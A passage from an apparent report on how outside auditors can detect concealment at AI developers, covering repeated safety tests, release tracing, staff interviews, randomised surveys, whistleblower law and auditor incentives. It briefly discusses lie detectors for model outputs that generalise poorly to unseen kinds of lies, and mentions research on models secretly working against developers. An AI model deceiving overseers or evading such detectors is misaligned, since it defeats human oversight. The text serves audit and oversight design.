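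The classifiers had fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers each, whereas large language models have billions. The detector learned from thousands of responses already labelled as true or false, and it faced only one kind of manipulation. A related experiment suggests that last limitation could matter a great deal. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of lie told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds they had not seen. The scores for false responses are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would achieve at an AI company. The failure with yes-or-no answers alone is easier to generalise, because those answers contained almost no information about which input had produced them.

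### Repeating the developer's own tests

An auditor can also repeat some of the tests that support the developer's safety claims. The auditor should choose which tests to repeat and have its own staff run them. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 480 of 500 dangerous requests. If the auditor sends the same 500 requests and gets 475 refusals, chance could easily explain the difference, but it could not plausibly explain a drop to 440.

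The developer may have changed the model since the first test, run it with different settings, or marked the replies with different software. The auditor needs the original model, settings and marking software to rule these out. Developers would have to keep old models available for this, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

The auditor should then write 500 new requests of the same kind. If the model refuses 478 of the old requests but only 410 of the new ones, the reported score was accurate but a poor guide to ordinary use, like Volkswagen's laboratory results. The developer may have trained the model on the old requests, perhaps by accident, or the new requests may be harder. Trying both sets on another company's model would help separate these explanations, as the BMW helped interpret the Volkswagen results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors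 set their own measures instead of merely confirming the ones a company has chosen.

Repeating a test can also expose selective reporting. If a model's score typically varies by two points from run to run, the best of 20 runs will be nearly four points above its average. A repeat will usually score lower, and the developer's computing records should show the other 19 runs. Staff may have had good reasons to discard some runs, such as a software fault, but they should have recorded them at the time.

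### Following one release from start to finish

Financial auditors often follow a single transaction from the first order to the final accounts to see whether a company's procedures work as described. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same with a past decision to release a model. The auditor should choose the release, preferably one from before the developer knew about the audit. The public release date gives the auditor a fixed point to check the internal records against.

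| Stage | What to collect | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a version to test | The model file's fingerprint and the test dates | The released file differs from the tested one, and nobody repeated the tests |
| Testing | Every result, including from runs that staff stopped | The final report leaves out an unfavourable result |
| Reviewing the risks | Drafts, comments and objections | A serious objection disappears between drafts without a reply |
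| Approving the release | The meeting invitation, the minutes and the signed decision | Staff wrote the approval after the model was already public |
| Putting the model into use | The deployment record and the first weeks of alerts | Staff turned on a promised safeguard three weeks late |

A late change to the model may be harmless, for example if engineers fixed a spelling error in its instructions. The auditor can ask the engineers to show the exact change and explain why they thought new tests were unnecessary.

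Examining the records of past releases tests whether the procedure on show is the one the company follows. A developer could stage a safety meeting for visitors, but a release from eight months ago would already have left drafts, test results and messages in several departments. One release cannot establish how the company handled the others, so the auditor should pick at least two, including one that the company made in a hurry. Staff are most likely to have skipped a step just after a competitor released a better model, when commercial pressure is strongest.

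### Watching ordinary work

Staff may take more care while an auditor is watching, as the hospital study suggested, so the auditor should compare their work during the visit with records from before it. If engineers answer alerts within ten minutes during the visit, but the paging company's records show a typical delay of nine hours over the previous three months, the visit was not representative. The developer might have hired more staff in the meantime, and its payroll would show when they started.

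Unrehearsed tasks reveal more than a prepared demonstration. The auditor could choose an alert from two months ago and ask the engineer on duty to find the evidence and show how the team dealt with it. Someone who does this work every day should know where to look, even if they did not handle that alert. The auditor should also watch a night or weekend shift, when fewer managers are present and AI agents may still be running.

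Access records can reveal whether a routine existed before the visit. Suppose a developer says its safety team reviews a dashboard of agent activity every morning. If the records show that most of the team first opened the dashboard two days before the auditor arrived, the routine is probably new. The developer may have replaced an older dashboard, in which case the old one should have its own record of daily use.

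## What can staff interviews reveal when people are coached or afraid?

Some incidents leave no trace except what a few employees remember. An employee can also tell an auditor in five minutes that a second set of records exists, what it leaves out and who ordered it. Working that out from mismatched documents might take weeks. But the people who know most usually depend on the firm for their income, and the firm may have told them what to say.

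### The chance that someone speaks

Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 employees know about a second set of records, and an auditor interviews ten employees at random. The chance that all ten come from the 80 who know nothing is

80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 ≈ 0.095

The auditor therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If each person who knows has only a 10 per cent chance of saying so, each interview has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the records, and the ten interviews together have about an 18 per cent chance. The auditor will probably interview someone who knows about the records and still not learn of them. If each person who knows had a 50 per cent chance of speaking, the chance of exposing the records would rise to about 65 per cent.

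Silence in interviews is therefore weak evidence that a firm is honest. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the firm has a second set of records should still put the chance at about 45 per cent after ten interviews in which nobody mentions one.

The calculation assumes that each witness decides independently, but fear tends to spread among colleagues. In the extreme case, either every witness would speak (a 10 per cent chance) or none would (90 per cent), and the auditor's chance of hearing about the records falls to 9 per cent.

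Witnesses may also be hard to find. If 12 of 2,000 employees know about an incident missing from the records, ten random interviews have a 6 per cent chance of including one of them. The auditor can improve those odds by using the paging company's records to identify who was on call. If 12 of the 15 people on that week's rota knew, any ten people chosen from the rota would include at least seven witnesses. Even if each witness had only a 10 per cent chance of speaking, the auditor would have about a 57 per cent chance of hearing about the incident.

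### Choosing whom to ask, and where

A firm that chooses the interviewees can choose people who know nothing about the concealed records. The auditor should instead pick names from a full staff list, check that list against payroll, and announce the names on the day. If a manager says someone is on leave, the auditor can arrange a later call and note the absence in the report.

Auditors can also protect the people who talk by interviewing some who probably know nothing. If an auditor interviews only the three engineers who handled an incident in March and then asks for its records, the firm will know that one of them talked. Interviewing ten people for the same length of time would make it harder to guess who it was.

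Privacy matters too, as Transparentem's interviews away from the factory showed, but people may keep quiet even in private. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) examines data from an earlier survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, conducted in their communities. Twenty per cent of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 per cent said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11 per cent and zero.

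Part of this gap arises because several workers can witness the same attack. Still, it is hard to believe that no worker had suffered sexual harassment when one in nine had seen it. People seem to find it easier to describe what they saw than what happened to them, and they may also find it harder to describe what they did themselves. An auditor at an AI developer might therefore learn more by asking "Have you seen anyone change an incident review after it closed?" than by asking "Did you change one?" But the first question could also lead people to repeat rumours.

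### Comparing separate accounts

Coached staff can learn a story but can't rehearse every detail, so the auditor can interview them separately and ask each about small facts that nobody would have thought to prepare.

Suppose five engineers all say the use of a stray password in March was a planned test. The auditor asks each one who proposed the test, who knew about it beforehand and what they were doing when the alert arrived. Four say everyone on call knew. The fifth, who was on call, describes waking at 3 a.m. and phoning a manager in alarm. This contradiction concerns whether there was a planned test at all, so it matters far more than a disagreement about who chaired the review meeting would.

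This method has some experimental support. In a 2009 study led by the psychologist Aldert Vrij, some pairs of volunteers had eaten lunch together in a restaurant and others only pretended they had. An interviewer separately asked each member of a pair unexpected questions about the layout and the order of events, and had them draw the restaurant. By comparing the answers within each pair, the researchers correctly classified up to 80 per cent of the liars and truth-tellers. The volunteers had little at stake and were describing a single recent meal. Honest engineers recalling an incident from eight months ago will disagree about much more, so the auditor should check their differences against calendars and messages before drawing any conclusion.

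Auditors also need to hold the interviews close together in time. If two engineers have lunch together between their interviews, the second may arrive knowing the questions.

### How reliable are the signs of coaching?

Staff may have been coached if several of them use the same unusual phrase, or if someone answers a question the auditor hasn't asked yet. Another common sign is an employee who can recite the incident policy but can't describe the last incident they handled.

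All of these can have innocent causes. Training courses give everyone the same phrases, and company lawyers tell honest employees to keep their answers short. Suppose 60 per cent of coached employees use stock phrases, but so do 30 per cent of uncoached ones. If the auditor first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that an employee was coached, hearing a stock phrase should raise that estimate only to about 18 per cent.

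Body language is a poor guide to whether an interviewee is lying. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An honest employee who is afraid of losing their job may look just as nervous as a liar.

Vague answers are useful because the auditor can follow them up. If someone says the team reviews every alert, the auditor can ask them to open last Tuesday's alerts and show how. The auditor can also ask for briefing notes and invitations to preparation sessions. A note telling staff not to mention an incident in March would be much better evidence than their manner.

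### Former staff, contractors and worker-run monitoring

Former employees may speak more freely because they no longer have a job to lose. The auditor can get a list of everyone who left in the past year and choose some at random, to avoid relying only on those with a grievance. People who left angrily may exaggerate, but they can also point to a document or date that the auditor can check. Contractors are also useful, because someone who repaired a server for the developer may know about the damage without knowing what the developer told the auditor.

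Former staff may still face risks in speaking to an auditor, because they may owe the company confidentiality and many at AI companies hold shares. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after journalists reported on them. An auditor should ask the company for a written waiver that allows former staff and contractors to discuss anything within the scope of the audit.

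Worker-run monitoring is meant to make current employees more willing to speak. The best-known example is the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, started on tomato farms in Florida. Workers teach other workers their rights during paid hours, and a separate monitoring body runs a 24-hour complaints line. Its auditors aim to interview at least half of the workers on a farm. The programme bans retaliation against anyone who complains, and large buyers have signed binding agreements to stop buying from farms it suspends.

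In the example of 100 employees, interviewing 50 would raise the chance of hearing about the second set of records from 18 to about 64 per cent, even if no one became more willing to speak. Most of the evidence for the programme comes from its own audits and complaints, so it is hard to tell how much each part contributes. AI developers have no such buyers, but they could still let staff elect a few colleagues to deal with the auditor, and let the auditor run a complaints line all year. Staff could then complain long after an audit, so a call in June would not point to someone the auditor interviewed in March.

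### Adding noise to protect people who speak

Garbled reporting is another way to protect staff who speak up. This survey method randomly changes some answers to "yes", so no single "yes" shows that a person spoke up.

Suppose a survey asks 100 employees whether they know of a second set of records, and the software changes 20 per cent of the "no" answers to "yes". If 20 people answer "yes" and 80 answer "no", the software changes 16 of the 80, so it records 36 answers as "yes". An auditor who sees only the 36 per cent can work backwards:

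(36% − 20%) / 80% = 20%

The method estimates the share of people who meant to answer "yes". If some people are still afraid to do so, that share will be lower than the share who know about concealed records. Chance also affects the estimate, unless the software changes a fixed number of answers.

Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965. In a common version, each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully, so a "yes" may reflect only the die. But a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no". If many people do this, each remaining "yes" becomes more incriminating, and even fewer people will risk one. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had the survey system randomly change some "no" answers to "yes", a method they call hard garbling.

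### The experiment in Bangladesh

They tested it with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employed more than 25,000 people. Its senior managers had asked for the research because they wanted to improve relations with workers. A university institute surveyed workers at two of the company's factories by phone, outside working hours and at times when the workers expected to have privacy. All the interviewers were women.

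The interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each of the three, they read out examples and asked for a single "yes" or "no", so workers didn't have to say which acts had occurred.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. About half answered directly. For the others, the system had already selected two in every ten responses to record as "yes", whatever the worker said. Interviewers explained that the system would sometimes record a "no" as a "yes", but never a "yes" as a "no". The researchers also tested two other ways of building trust. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some left out questions that would identify the worker's team and supervisor.

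The researchers tried to reach 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245 of them, or 63 per cent. They then dropped 101 surveys by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure for entering answers, and one with a worker under 18. This left 2,143 workers, 81 per cent of them women.

| Type of harassment | Reported under the basic direct survey | Estimated increase from garbling, in percentage points | Relative increase |
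|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three increases, but the relative figures for physical and sexual harassment are less precise than they look because the rates in the basic survey correspond to only about six or seven workers out of roughly 390. For physical harassment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about two to seven percentage points.

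Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own. They may have helped when combined with garbling, but the evidence was reasonably strong only for reports of threats. Garbling increased those reports much more among men than among women. Friendly conversation may have made men less willing to report, perhaps because a stranger's friendliness made them suspicious.

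Workers might have responded to the reassuring script without understanding the garbling. To test for confusion, the researchers included a harmless question that everyone answered directly, and the answers did not differ between the groups. Garbling also protects people who make false accusations, and nobody independently observed the supervisors, so the experiment can't show how many of the extra reports were true.

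Boudreau and colleagues also found that a team with at least one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8 per cent chance of having two or more among the workers surveyed. A rule requiring two people to come forward would therefore have missed most cases. An auditor who ignores any claim that a second employee won't confirm could make the same mistake, and would do better to look for a document that supports the claim.

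### Garbled reporting at an AI developer

Nobody has shown that the method works on engineers who know about an incident missing from the records. Engineers may understand the method better than garment workers do, but they may also think harder about how their employer could defeat it.

An auditor could ask all 100 employees in a department whether they know of a serious incident missing from the official list. The survey software would choose exactly 20 of them in advance and record their answers as "yes" whatever they said. Any total above 20 would mean that somebody else had answered "yes". If 20 employees knew of such an incident and each had a 10 per cent chance of saying so, the total would exceed 20 about 81 per cent of the time, whereas ten interviews would have an 18 per cent chance of producing a disclosure. Most of the gain comes from asking everyone, which is easy with a short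 survey. If garbling the answers also made employees twice as likely to speak, the survey's chance would rise to about 97 per cent.

The protection is weaker if the developer sees individual answers, because it may know which staff could have known about the concealed records. Suppose 20 people knew and two of them said so. The software records 22 people as "yes", including those two and, by chance, about four others who knew. A manager who looked only at the 20 would have about six suspects instead of 22. The auditor should keep individual answers from the developer and treat garbling as a safeguard in case they leak. Staff also have to trust that the software really changes answers, which may be difficult if the developer is paying the auditor.

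Even a convincing total shows only that something is missing. The auditor would still have to find it by tracing alerts, repairs and bills, or by asking another garbled question about when it happened. A few false answers could also make the auditor search when nothing is missing, so the total is a reason to investigate rather than a finding.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows why staff at an AI company might hesitate to speak to an auditor. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the breach.

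Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get that access removed.

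OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's research leaders as saying the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but did not say what it was.

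The most detailed account of the dismissals is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. All three denied sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denied leaking any to the press. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason it gave for the dismissals.

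Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in defending their own version. A company is entitled to protect the design of its models, and disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. CNBC (2026) quoted a post by Balesni saying these colleagues feared the company would search their phones. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI. If such fear reduced each witness's chance of speaking from 10 to 5 per cent, the auditor's 18 per cent chance in the earlier example would fall to about 10 per cent.

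Clear rules on what employees may share would help both sides, and Korbak has called for them. The Hindustan Times report says that Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. An employee who wants to mention a missing incident can check that list instead of guessing what a general duty to protect sensitive information covers. The developer should also provide an approved channel to the auditor and promise in writing not to monitor it, so that nobody needs to use a private app.

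### What Apollo Research can publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced work with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

OpenAI decides which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo's assessors. Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If other employees approach the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can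 ask to speak to more people. Formal conversations must be on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

These terms suit a technical study, in which the assessors mainly need engineers to explain how a system works, but they are poor for finding concealed records. The interview calculation no longer applies, because the audited company controls the sample. An employee who isn't on the list also has no confidential way to report an incident missing from the records.

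Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is defensible because an employee may be wrong or repeat a rumour, and an attestation turns a casual remark into a formal statement for which the company is responsible. The rule also encourages assessors to look for documents, as a careful auditor would anyway.

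Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager removed an incident from the log. If Apollo then asked OpenAI to attest to this, OpenAI would learn that someone had talked, and if only five people knew, it could probably guess who. A company hiding the incident would also have reason to refuse. Readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what.

Apollo would do better to treat the remark as a lead and look for the incident in other records, requesting a whole month of alerts so that the request doesn't single out one night. This works only if the agreed scope covers those records, and NPR quoted an outside researcher who said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat. When Apollo needs an attestation, it could ask for 30 at once, most of them on routine matters. A better agreement would let the assessor publish the substance of an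 unconfirmed account, labelled as such, alongside the company's reply.

### Legal protection for staff who talk

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to public authorities and to people inside the company.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | To whom they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate |
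| Illinois' AI safety law | Certain employees | State or federal authorities, and colleagues with power to act |
| The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company's reporting channel and public authorities, or the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025 | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

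The last column does not include private auditors, so an engineer in California who tells only the auditor about a missing incident may have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General. SB 53 also covers only a narrow group of employees, which may not include an engineer who maintains servers and happens to see a deleted alert. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government.

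The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to receive internal reports on its behalf, and the preamble mentions auditors as one possibility. A developer could therefore avoid this problem by making its auditor part of its official reporting channel. The directive also requires an employer to prove in court that it acted for another reason, once an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm.

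California's law may also help an auditor. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. An auditor can ask for what was shared each quarter and check whether every incident in it is on the official list. A developer that left an incident off the list would have to explain the omission to its directors as well as to the auditor.

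Legal protection usually helps employees only after they have been harmed. An employee may win a case two years after losing a job, and by then may have lost shares worth more than the salary. To reduce that risk, the audit contract could let anyone dismissed within a year of speaking to the auditor keep vesting shares until an independent arbitrator has reviewed the dismissal.

### Paying for information

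Another possibility is to reward people who report concealment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill two US senators introduced in 2025, would similarly pay people who report the smuggling of AI chips.

Copying these terms would do little under the Illinois law. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which would not exceed the Commission's threshold. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million, which would earn the informant between $300,000 and $900,000. A senior researcher could easily have more than that in shares. A useful bounty would need larger penalties or a separate fund, perhaps with every developer contributing in proportion to its revenue.

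Bounties also create bad incentives. An employee might wait for a small omission to grow into a large violation before reporting it, or report a misunderstanding in the hope of a reward. The fund could pay only for information that the auditor confirms from other records, and pay more for early reports than late ones.

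## Will the auditor look hard and report what it finds?

An auditor may know how to find concealed records and still not try, because thorough work is expensive and a damaging report could lose it the next contract. Most audited firms choose and pay their own auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audits and how to improve them comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

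Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

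Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of 473 plants in two industrial regions, they randomly selected 233 for the new arrangement and left the other 240 to choose and pay their own auditors. For the selected plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
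- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, and the rest $700 or $800.

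Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the ordinary plants, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might.

At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates (soot and dust) were above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

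| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, central fund and back-checks | 39% | 14% |

Accurate readings can also bunch near the legal limit, because a plant may clean its smoke only as much as the law requires. But in that case, the back-checks would have bunched there too.

Across all pollutants, about 56 per cent of back-checks at the ordinary plants met the limit, whereas the auditors reported that about 85 per cent of readings did. The new arrangement cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each such firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit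 under the new one. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when they had a reason to.

The plants knew the audit dates under both arrangements, but the gap between audit readings and later back-checks was much smaller under the new one. Most of the gap under the old arrangement therefore can't be explained by advance warning, even though a plant could have run its filters harder on the day to get a low but true reading. Where the auditor is the main problem, a pre-announced audit can become far more truthful without being made a surprise.

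The selected plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings varied) lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost power less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 70 per cent for those above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

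The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because with only a central fund, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and with only higher fees, auditors could keep the extra money without doing better audits. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the back-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

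### Who pays for factory audits, and who carries them out

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied the same problem using existing records. The records came from one of the world's largest social-audit companies and covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

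| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| At least one auditor had visited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| An all-female team, compared with an all-male one | 0.35 more |
| A mixed team, compared with an all-male one | Nearly 0.5 more |
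| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could easily be chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Having an auditor with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

These effects are small compared with the result in Gujarat, but the studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they didn't know how many violations each factory had. A team that records more may be more observant, or it may list trivial faults that another team would ignore. Auditors who return to a factory may have grown friendly with its managers, or may look for the same problems as last time.

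Nobody assigned the auditors or the payer at random either. The audit company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability. Buyers usually decided who paid and, according to interviews, did not base the decision on a factory's record. But if a factory improved in the year it started paying, the data would make its auditors look more lenient than they were.

Auditors also found fewer violations with each successive audit, and 2.8 fewer in the fourth than in the first. As with the Indian drug plants, the fall could reflect better practice or better concealment. The same two explanations will be possible when an AI developer's auditor finds fewer problems every year.

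### One audit, several reports

An auditor who finds a problem can still leave it out of the report. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in a separate email. Several thought the pressure was greater when the client was the factory rather than the brand. An audit firm that complies with such a request itself produces a second set of records, and anyone who sees only the formal report will be misled.

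Canning (2025), in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, accuses the inspection company Intertek of writing up one audit in three different ways to suit its client. The audit was of V.K. Garment, a clothing factory in Thailand that employed migrant workers. Canning also accuses Intertek of breaching workers' confidentiality and apparently trying to discredit a worker's testimony during a legal case.

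These are one side's allegations. Canning wrote for Partners for Dignity and Rights, a group that campaigns for binding agreements between companies and workers, and the case was still before the UK courts when the report appeared in June 2025. Intertek could argue that several versions of an audit need not be deceptive, because a factory and a buyer may need different formats and an auditor should correct a draft when new evidence arrives. It could also argue that an auditor has to test workers' claims as well as managers', particularly when the workers are seeking compensation.

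To decide between these accounts, a court would need to know when Intertek wrote each version, who asked for the changes, and whether each reader knew that other versions existed. An auditor can prepare for such questions by giving an outsider a fingerprint of every draft, as a developer might do with its incident log. It should also keep the client's comments. If a finding disappears between the second draft and the third, the auditor can then show whether it removed the finding because of new evidence or because the client complained.

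### When stricter audits lead to more hiding

Even an honest and thorough auditor can make matters worse if the firm responds by hiding more. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) models a supplier that can spend money on preventing harm, hiding problems from the auditor, or both.

In an invented example, a factory has a contract worth 100 and loses it if an audit finds a danger. If the factory does nothing, it will certainly be dangerous. Taking care costs 10 and removes the danger half the time. Hiding costs 30 and conceals a danger nine times out of ten. The table shows the factory's expected profit when an audit has a 40 or an 80 per cent chance of finding a danger that the factory has not hidden.

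| What the factory does | Profit at 40% | Profit at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 |
| Takes care | **70** | 50 |
| Hides | 66 | **62** |
| Takes care and hides | 58 | 56 |

When the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the factory does best by taking care, and it is dangerous half the time. At 80 per cent, it does best by hiding and taking no care, so it is always dangerous. The buyer may believe the factory has become safer, because the share of audits that find a danger falls from 20 to 8 per cent. Keeping the chance of detection at 40 per cent but adding a fine of 100 for failure would have the same effect as doubling the chance.

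The reason is that a well-hidden danger is unlikely to cost the factory its contract, so preventing it is worth less. In the model, stricter auditing backfires when extra hiding doesn't become expensive quickly enough to discourage it. If *h* is the chance that hiding succeeds and *C*(*h*) is its cost, the condition is

(1 − *h*) × *C*″(*h*) < *C*′(*h*)

*C*′ is the cost of a little more hiding, and *C*″ is how fast that cost rises. For example, if the cost of hiding grows with the square of *h*, more auditing reduces care once hiding succeeds more than half the time.

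Under this condition, Plambeck and Taylor found that publicising bad audit reports also makes a supplier hide more and take less care. Penalties for causing harm, or for trying to deceive the auditor, can be counterproductive too. But paying the supplier less makes it take more care, because it has less to lose by failing the audit.

This result is theoretical, and the evidence that real suppliers meet the condition is anecdotal. Nike described something similar in its 2012 sustainability report. Supply Chain Digest quotes the company as saying of monitoring, "Often, it only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems."

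The most direct remedy is to make hiding harder. If hiding worked only half the time, the factory would earn 30 by hiding at the 80 per cent level and 50 by taking care. According to Newswise, when Taylor presented an earlier version of the model, Taylor suggested that buyers and campaigners work together to make hiding more costly, for example through employee hotlines.

In a shallow audit, an AI developer's staff can easily delete an entry from a log, and an auditor who relies on the log will probably miss the deletion. Raising the fines or repeating the audit every quarter could then encourage more deletion. The money would be better spent on comparing the log with the paging company's records, which would make deletion less likely to work.

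### Treating disclosed faults more leniently

Another remedy is to punish a developer less for an incident it reports than for one it hides. Suppose hiding an incident costs the developer 1, and the auditor has a 20 per cent chance of finding it and imposing a penalty of 10. The expected cost of hiding the incident is then 3, so the developer will hide it if the penalty for reported incidents is 5, but report it if that penalty is 2.

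But leniency can also weaken the developer's reason to prevent incidents. If preventing an incident costs 2.5, the developer will prevent it when the cheapest alternative is hiding it for 3, but not when it can report it for 2. A charge of 2.8 for a reported incident encourages both prevention and reporting, because prevention costs less than reporting, which costs less than hiding. If prevention costs 4, no charge can encourage both while hiding costs only 3, so the auditor first has to make hiding riskier. A 50 per cent chance of discovery raises the cost of hiding to 6, and a charge of 5 for reported incidents then works.

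The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. It can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, so companies still have a reason to comply. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

Auditors of AI developers would need similar limits. A developer might otherwise confess only when the auditor was about to find an incident, so leniency should end before the auditor announces which alerts it will check. A developer could also hide one grave incident among 300 trivial reports. To guard against this, the auditor can require a severity rating for each report and check a sample of the ratings.

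### Who controls what AI evaluators publish

Under the Illinois law, the developer will choose and pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be honest in a market with few audit firms, though they add that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. In AI auditing there are also few clients, which gives each one more power over its auditor. An audit firm with four AI clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its AI income if one left.

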